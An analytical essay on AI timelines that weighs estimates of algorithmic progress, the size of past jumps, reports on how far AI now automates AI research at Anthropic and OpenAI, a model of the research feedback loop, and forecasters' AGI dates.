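N and D again stand for weights and training tokens, t is the time in years, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. In their best fit, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). They estimate that better methods produced a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more.

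Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, though the figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 46. Because such reductions multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. This fits the view of Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind that many small changes matter more than a few breakthroughs.

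Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by experiment. They trained small transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017, and compared them with LSTMs. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

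The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, however. To reach a fairly poor score, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated three gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, which showed that developers had been making models too large for their data
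- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Together these come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two largest items for 88%.

The two studies disagree about the transformer partly because the equation Ho and colleagues used gives it the same proportional advantage at every scale. If the advantage grows with compute, their method counts that growth as general progress over time. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that period, the method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch.

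That explanation of the disagreement is convincing, but the 352-fold estimate is shaky. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million weights and, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also concede that more careful tuning might have made LSTMs scale better. The 22,000-fold estimate is also problematic, because companies with more compute may also have better methods, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could shrink the gain about tenfold.

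Neither study separates better algorithms from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on various combinations of training recipe and dataset, using one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The tests were easy and mostly multiple choice. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have enough capacity to absorb poor text as well.

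Training on another model's output can save even more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train.

DeepMind's reading is therefore most plausible for the years since the transformer, in which developers have made many modest changes to their models and a great deal of progress on data. It fits the whole period since 2012 less well, because the largest single gain probably came from changing the architecture.

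Extrapolations of effective compute should account for scale. The earlier figure of about 90-fold growth in three years without rising hardware spending assumed a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. But Patel and Han found a combined gain of only 1.57-fold a year at a small, fixed budget. At that rate, with chips improving 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 13-fold over three years (1.5 × 1.57 ≈ 2.36 a year, and 2.36³ ≈ 13). Their experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so 13-fold is probably too low. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes those later stages of training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

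### How large the jumps were

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is the broadest study of sudden technological progress. The group wanted to know whether AI was likely to jump suddenly on its way to human-level abilities. It measured the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new entry was 30 units above the trend, the jump would count as 30 years.

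The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many through questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They examined 37 trends and found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of progress on at least one measure. One example is the first nuclear weapons, judged by explosive power per kilogram. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts five more clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years. In all, the group lists 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

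Large jumps happen, but these counts don't show how often. People suggested technologies because they already suspected a jump, so a random sample would contain fewer jumps. A jump on one measure may also have little practical effect at first.

Past shifts in AI look small by this standard. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reached 15.3% in 2012. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, the 2012 winner would have had an error rate of 23.4%. AlexNet was therefore about three and a half years ahead of the trend, although that trend is based on only one year's improvement.

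If the compute needed for a given score halves every 8.4 months, the transformer's 7.2-fold saving was worth two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving at about 77-fold for 2017 training runs, which would be worth a little over four years. They also cite an estimate that reasoning matched up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or about two years and four months of progress.

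None of these comes close to ten years. But measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small when the field moves this fast. Even the thousandfold compute saving that Byrnes expects from a brain-like algorithm would equal only seven years of progress, yet a developer who suddenly needed a thousandth of the compute would have a huge advantage.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributes it to reasoning models. One reason may be that companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it still used little of their compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had grown to use the compute available. Another method that ran on existing chips could also start with a modest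 result and then improve unusually fast for a few years.

### Proving an idea on a small budget

Researchers did not need the largest computers of their day to show that AlexNet and the transformer worked. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards. Google's researchers trained the larger version of their first transformer on eight graphics processors in three and a half days, a run that a university laboratory could have afforded.

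In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips at a time. Among the improvements that used a lot of compute, the amount needed doubled every year.

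These figures count a minor adjustment and a major advance equally. The most valuable ideas may be the hardest to recognise in small tests. For example, LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at very small scale. According to Byrnes, the error that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected probably went unnoticed because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small experiments and would overtake them only with more compute.

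A small laboratory can still look for such methods by training models of several sizes and checking whether the gap to the standard method narrows as the models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's lead over the LSTM grow in models small enough to fit on a phone. Such a result can't prove that the trend will continue, but it could persuade a large company to pay for a bigger test.

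Reasoning also needed a strong pretrained model, which small laboratories could not have made for themselves. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work on language models once the base models were good enough. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000, after spending about $5.6 million on the base model's final training run.

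The hybrid and new-paradigm paths therefore differ in who can make the first discovery. Researchers usually have to test additions to today's models on a strong model, although outsiders can now use open models for this. A system that learns from scratch could start in a small laboratory, but its early results might be too weak to attract the money needed to scale it up.

### Whether today's data centres would shorten the wait

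Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that scaling took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies have now already scaled up. Training the first large transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training GPT-3 three years later took about 3.1 × 10²³, more than 13,000 times as many. A data centre with 100,000 modern chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could repeat the GPT-3 run in a little over two hours.

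He expects companies to keep scaling language models as long as it works. If it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already knew, and progress would resume from where language models had left off.

Limited computing power explains only part of the wait, though. ChatGPT appeared two and a half years after GPT-3, and in that time OpenAI had to learn how to make a model follow instructions. During those years, developers also divided their compute badly between model size and data. A new paradigm would bring its own mistakes, and some would show up only in large runs. Patel and Han think the main achievement of research on model design was making larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. Google and Anthropic took a few months to follow o1, but they could build on models they already had.

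Existing data centres would also help some ideas much more than others. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks won this lottery because graphics cards, designed for video games, also happened to be good at multiplying large grids of numbers. In 2012, a Google team used 1,000 computers to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video frames. A year later, a Stanford team trained a network of the same size on three computers with graphics cards.

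Chip designers have since specialised further. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second in its matrix-multiplication units and 19.5 trillion in its general-purpose ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. Suppose a new method needs a tenth as many operations as a transformer, but none of them can run in the faster units. It would take 1.6 times as long on this chip, and its inventors might conclude that it was no good. A method that needed a thousandth as many operations would still run about 60 times faster than the transformer. The lottery therefore mainly disadvantages modest improvements, which could include early versions of much better ideas.

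Researchers can sometimes adapt an idea to the hardware. For the state-space model Mamba-2, they rearranged the calculations so that most became matrix multiplications, which made its core operation several times faster than the original Mamba's.

LeCun's and Silver's systems could use today's data centres with few changes. Sutton's agents would use the same chips less efficiently. Graphics processors are efficient because they handle many examples at once, and an agent that learns from one stream of experience in real time would leave much of the chip idle.

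A pulse-based system that needed its own chips would be delayed the longest. Google took 15 months to design, build and install its first AI chip in its data centres, and that was a fairly simple chip for running already-trained networks. Producing a new kind of chip in the quantities AI companies use today would take years longer.

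## Whether current AI systems could find the next paradigm

Language models might discover a method that leads to transformative AI even if they never become transformative themselves. If so, each improvement in today's models would raise both the chance of finding a new paradigm and the chance that none is needed. Someone who thinks language models will never be transformative could therefore still expect transformative AI soon. A system built with the new method would belong to the new-paradigm path, even if a language model had written its code.

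*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". But Good was writing about a machine that had already overtaken its designers, and it is less obvious that a system with serious gaps could find its own replacement. Some sceptics think it would first have to match human researchers, which they doubt it can do.

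### Three steps, and the one that needs originality

The argument that language models could invent their successor goes like this:

1. AI agents take over the routine work of experiments, such as writing code, launching training runs and analysing the results.
2. Researchers can then test many more ideas in the same time.
3. One of those ideas is a much better way of learning, and people or agents develop it until it works at scale.

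The first step is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

The second step takes compute as well as labour. A data centre with 100,000 modern chips could repeat GPT-3's training run about 4,000 times a year. That is plenty for researchers who know roughly which kinds of design to try, but far too few to search billions of possible designs blindly.

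The third step requires conceptual originality. A person or an AI system has to propose a way of learning that isn't a variation on the existing one, and persist with it while the early results are poor. Sarma and colleagues at RAND present the opposing view, that current systems may be unable to invent architectures that would succeed where current ones fall short. Small experiments can also mislead. LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at very small scale, so an agent that ranked designs by their results in tiny models might have discarded the transformer.

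However, the third step may take less originality than it seems to. If the next paradigm has already been published, as LeCun and Sutton believe, AI agents only have to pick out a promising idea among thousands of neglected ones and do the engineering that makes it work. That is much closer to what they already do well than inventing a paradigm would be.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's own research and development (R&D) on a scale designed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less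 than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. It found no work at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. The search for a new paradigm starts with choosing a problem, which a person still does at AL4. Claude could therefore lead all of Anthropic's research at AL4 while people still came up with every important idea.

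Sarma and colleagues recommend that anyone who assumes long timelines reconsider once AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. By August, Anthropic had already passed that threshold if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but was about halfway to it if AL4 is required.

Anthropic has also compared models' research judgement with people's. According to the news site gentic.news, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a real improvement in judgement, but choosing a research project is a much bigger decision than choosing its next experiment.

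Agents still depend heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

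Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it introduced in April 2026, is evidence that AI is not yet supplying the breakthroughs. The model was much more capable than Anthropic's earlier ones, and the company credited human research for the gains it could identify. After interviewing the people responsible, it concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but did not publish it, so the public cannot check this conclusion.

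### What outsiders found

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, its training compute and its staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR staff came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to the summary quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

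METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But the estimated size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. METR's main benchmark estimate is 1.9-fold, other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the main estimate to 1.4.

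METR reached its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic's data and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot check much of the assessment. METR acknowledges that it may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose results can be checked and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen again recently.

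Even a 1.4-fold acceleration would matter, because forecasters had not expected much so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. Todd still thought in spring 2026 that AI was helping researchers noticeably but probably not speeding up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

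Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those using its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Such estimates deserve little weight, since experienced software developers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had based an earlier judgement about its models' research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

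But the twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right. Suppose AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The total time then falls by about half, to 0.45 + 0.55/12 of what it was. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. The work that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain, and that work may include coming up with original ideas.

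METR learned from Anthropic that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is the most relevant finding for the third step, and it supports RAND's doubt for now.

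Smaller tests of open-ended research are consistent with it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be especially critical of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, when METR's staff asked models to design AI evaluations, they found none of the designs useful.

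### Methods that machines have already found

Automated search has produced at least one change to the transformer later used in a very large model. In 2021, a Google team led by David So used an evolutionary algorithm to look for better language models. The algorithm made random changes to a model's program, trained the variants briefly and kept the best for further changes. One change it found was squaring the output of a simple function inside the network. The resulting design, Primer, needed about a third as much training compute as a standard transformer to reach the same performance at 1.9 billion weights. In 2024, Nvidia used the squared function in Nemotron-4, which has 340 billion weights.

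Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code. It found a faster way to do a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That gain matters at scale, but it is an engineering improvement and doesn't change how Gemini learns.

More ambitious discoveries have less evidence behind them. The reinforcement learning rule that Oh and Silver's program discovered has so far worked only in simulated worlds. In another 2025 project, ASI-Arch, AI agents ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs for linear attention that the project's developers considered state of the art. The developers tested these designs only in models with no more than a few hundred million weights.

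In all these projects, people chose what the system could vary and how to score the results. These choices limit what a search can find. The search by So's team scored designs on how well they predicted text, so it could never have led to an agent that learns without text. No AI system is publicly known to have proposed a new paradigm, or even a major new architecture, that held up at the scale of leading models.

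### Whether the feedback loop keeps going

The feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research could accelerate or fade, depending on how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, they finish it in the same time. If it takes four times as much, they need twice as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

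| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If the bottom row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and point out that practical limits normally slow it long before then in any finite system. The limits for AI research are unknown because its automation has only just begun.

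In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. Their estimate for the chess program Stockfish was slightly below the break-even point in the middle row, and their estimate for computer vision was above it, with wide margins of error. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its assessment.

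The table is also too optimistic about the near future. As long as people do part of the research, doubling the number of AI researchers won't double the amount of research done. Twice as many AI researchers would also have more experiments to run, and those experiments need the same chips that the AI researchers run on.

Even a loop that kept accelerating could make transformers a thousand times more efficient without producing a new paradigm. A language model could also help find a new paradigm without any loop, if a single good suggestion were enough.

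### An observation that would settle it

One well-documented discovery would settle the question in favour of the language models. An AI system would have to identify a weakness in current methods and propose a way of learning that nobody had suggested. Independent teams would then have to train models with both the new method and the standard one, at several sizes up to that of the leading models, and find that the new method kept its advantage. They would also need complete logs of what people and agents had contributed, to check where the idea came from.

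Anthropic may already have some evidence on whether AI can produce original ideas, because the data it gave METR included records of which staff were responsible for particular advances and internal documents about autonomous research by AI. Publishing even a short list of its main advances, with the source of each idea, would be more informative about originality than another rise in the automation index.

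Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much of their AI research companies have automated. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. This would help outsiders estimate how far the first two steps have gone, but a company could spend nearly all its research budget on chips and still get its best ideas from a few people.

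Researchers could run a historical version of the test much sooner. They would train a language model only on text from before 2014, when attention first appeared in translation systems. They would then give agents built on it the translation problems of the time and enough compute for experiments. Coming up with attention, or something equally useful, would be strong evidence that language models can take the third step. A failure would mean less, because a model trained on so little text would be weaker than today's.

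RAND's doubt would be hard to confirm, but several years of records could make it convincing. The records would have to show that every major change of method still came from a person, even though Claude and its competitors were leading nearly all the research at their companies and had plenty of compute for experiments.

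## What each path implies for timelines

Two people can agree about how promising each path is and still forecast different dates if they combine the paths differently. One may treat the paths as competing hypotheses, only one of which is true, while the other treats them as parallel projects, any of which could succeed.

### Rival states and competing projects

If the paths are rival descriptions, the chance of transformative AI by year t is

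P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Here w₁ is the probability that the current paradigm is enough, w₂ that it needs additions, and w₃ that it needs replacing. The weights add up to 1. Each F is the chance that transformative AI arrives by year t if the corresponding description is true. The first invented example, which gave 54%, used this formula.

The formula suits questions about what transformative AI requires. If transformative AI requires lasting weight updates, for example, no amount of extra compute can replace them.

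If the paths are projects, whichever succeeds first sets the date. Call each project's own chance of success by year t G₁, G₂ and G₃. These figures have to allow for the possibility that an approach never works. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − G₁(t)) × (1 − G₂(t)) × (1 − G₃(t))

This formula gave the 67% in the made-up example of three routes to HLMI. It suits cases where several approaches could work and nobody knows which team will finish first.

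The same news changes a forecast differently under the two formulas. If a well-funded laboratory starts work on a new way of learning, a forecaster using the second formula should expect transformative AI slightly sooner, because one more project might succeed. If she learns that a new way of learning is *necessary*, the first formula will usually give her a later date, because she has to move weight to a slower path.

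A careful forecaster can use both. If the current paradigm is enough, a hybrid or a new paradigm might still produce transformative AI first, so F₁ should be the chance of arrival by any route, not just by scaling. A forecaster who considers only scaling when estimating F₁ will tend to predict too late a date. If the current paradigm needs additions, scaling alone can't succeed, and the competition is between a hybrid and a new paradigm.

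### How long until the next shift

F₃ is the hardest number to estimate because there is no trend to extend. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a rule of thumb he calls Lindy's Law, under which the wait for the next event is likely to be about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects something equally revolutionary in another nine years, with a 25% chance of it within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so he expects a shift that large in another sixteen years, with a 25% chance of it within about five.

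He gives the results without deriving them, but the derivation is short. Suppose a years have passed since the last shift, and the whole gap between shifts will turn out to be L years long. If we have no idea whether we are near the beginning or the end of the gap, the fraction that has already passed, a/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next shift comes within t years if L is no more than a + t, or in other words if a/L is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is

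1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, and one quarter when t = a/3. With a = 9, the median is 9 years and the 25th percentile is 3 years. The distribution has a long tail, so there is a 10% chance that the wait will exceed 81 years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same argument in 1993 about how long things such as the human species will last. The argument uses only the time elapsed since a starting event, so the result depends heavily on which event is chosen. The table takes its dates from Alexander's list of landmarks and shows the chance of another shift within seven years, which would leave three years to scale up the new method before a ten-year deadline.

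| Last comparable shift | Years since then (a) | Median wait | Chance of another within seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 2 years | 78% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 9 years | 44% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16 years | 30% |
| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 | 59 years | 11% |

The right starting point for this purpose depends on what a forecaster thinks is wrong with language models. LeCun would keep deep learning and change what the network predicts, so 2010 or 2017 is a reasonable choice. Byrnes wants a different learning algorithm, which would be a larger change than the transformer, so the bottom row may be a closer match for his view. Reasoning models are the wrong starting point because they continued the current paradigm.

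The rule would also have missed badly in 1976, nine years after the multilayer network. It would have given a median of 1985 for the next landmark on Alexander's list, which he dates to 2010. One miss of this size doesn't refute a rule with such a long tail, but it shows that the median is a poor guide to when the next landmark will arrive.

The next shift also may not be enough. If a shift the size of the transformer has only a 50% chance of leading to transformative AI, the 44% falls to 22%, plus a little for the chance that a second shift follows soon after.

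Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easy ideas first, which would make each gap longer than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers, and the two effects usually leave the gaps about equal. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI will soon contribute to the research, he treats his rule as an upper limit on the wait.

Growing research effort could greatly shorten the wait. If, for example, effort doubled every three years, the next 2.7 years would contain as much research as the past nine. Applying the rule to research effort instead of calendar time would then cut the median wait from nine years to 2.7.

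But most of the new researchers may be working on language models rather than on alternatives, which is the work that matters here. Alexander himself writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If he is right, his upper limit may not hold. The money that LeCun's and Silver's companies raised in 2026 suggests that work on alternatives is growing too, though from a small base.

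### When the weights matter

The chance of transformative AI within ten years depends on which path is needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 70% if the current paradigm is enough and 50% if the paradigm needs additions. If the paradigm needs replacing, the chance is 44%, from the waiting-time rule with a = 9 and an assumed three years to scale up. Three years is optimistic, because it is at the fast end of how long earlier methods took to reach general use.

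One forecaster gives the three paths weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, while her sceptical colleague gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The table shows their forecasts with this fast new paradigm and with two slower ones.

| If the current paradigm needs replacing | Chance within ten years | First forecaster | Sceptical colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift like the transformer, three years to scale up | 44% | 59% | 51% | 8 points |
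| Shift like deep learning, five years to scale up | 24% | 55% | 41% | 14 points |
| More than ten years of work after the discovery | 0% | 50% | 29% | 21 points |

One of these two people gives language models a 50% chance of being enough, and the other, a colleague, gives them 20%. In the top row, this disagreement hardly affects their forecasts for the next decade. The colleague has moved 30 points of weight from continuation to a new paradigm, so the difference between their forecasts is always 0.3 × (70% − F₃). Anyone who argues that transformative AI is far off because language models won't get there also needs to show that a replacement would be slow.

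The weights matter more for short deadlines. If scale-up takes three years, a still undiscovered paradigm can't produce transformative AI within the next three. If the other two paths have chances of 30% and 10% over that period (these numbers are also invented), the first forecaster gets 18% and her colleague 9%. A government deciding what to do before 2030 therefore has more reason to care about the dispute than one planning for 2040.

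Alexander argues that extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI even if they stop short of AGI, because he expects a replacement to pick up where they left off and progress at the same speed. That could happen if the new system inherits what language models can do. A system that learns from scratch, as Sutton and Silver want, would first have to relearn nearly everything, so years could pass with little visible progress.

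### What researchers believe about the paths

Genewein and colleagues claimed a broad consensus that the current paradigm will fall short, but they cited no survey for it. The closest support comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

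The survey accompanied a study by 24 researchers, which AAAI (2025) published in March. It had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of only part of the sample, perhaps the people with the strongest opinions about AGI.

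The Decoder's headline mentions language models, but the survey question was about current AI approaches in general, and only about scaling them up. A respondent who expected AGI from a language model with a good memory could still answer "very unlikely". In the survey's section on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. That points towards a hybrid, although it is hard to say what half of the techniques would mean in practice.

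A forecaster also can't use 76% as the probability that scaling will fail. Suppose the doubters give scaling a 25% chance of success on average, and everyone else gives it 70%. The average across all respondents would then be 0.76 × 25% + 0.24 × 70%, or about a 36% chance of success and a 64% chance of failure. Some of the doubters may have changed their minds, because they answered before AI systems solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and FrontierMath problems. The survey is good evidence that scaling alone was a minority view among academic researchers in early 2025, but weaker evidence of what they think now.

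### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts give a date but not the path that leads to it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known expert panel. In its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

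By July 2026, roughly 1,800 to 1,900 people had made forecasts on each of two AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Sarma and colleagues warn that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI because its questions need checkable criteria. They think this lower bar probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
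| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |

The institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which its experts consider 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, though multiplying two medians from a panel gives only a rough answer.

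These forecasts have moved much earlier in a few years. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The estimate from the survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. An estimate that can shift by 13 years in one year is probably not very precise.

Sarma and colleagues also describe a pattern in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. The evidence is limited, but the dates in the 2023 survey (2047) and the institute's update (2050) were both 24 years away at the time. Metaculus forecasts, however, have departed from this pattern.

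Experts also disagree widely about much narrower questions that don't depend on how AGI is defined. In 2025, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less.

Some forecasts do depend on a path. The AI Futures Project uses an even higher bar, AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its scenario *AI 2027* and similar forecasts extend current trends, so they are closer to estimates of F₁ than of P. Someone who accepts the project's dates for continuation but thinks the current paradigm has only a 50% chance of being enough should give those dates a much lower probability.

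Other forecasts depend on computing power. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train a system comparable to the human brain, and got a median of about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses with updated trends give central estimates of around 2030. The sceptics dispute this method's assumption that a suitable algorithm will be available once the hardware is, whichever path it comes from.

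People who think human-level AI needs a new paradigm don't always expect it to arrive late. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", though he allowed that it could take much longer. His central guess is close to that of people who expect scaling to be enough.

All these dates are for when AI can do the work, but transformative AI also has to spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI has spread much faster so far, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory. This delay would follow AGI on any of the three paths.

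### What an early or late arrival would reveal

Some people instead start from an arrival date and estimate how likely each path is. One of Byrnes' critics estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models, including reinforcement learning on top of them, will have been the key paradigm. Because an early arrival favours whichever path is fastest, this is not the same as a 65% chance that language models are enough.

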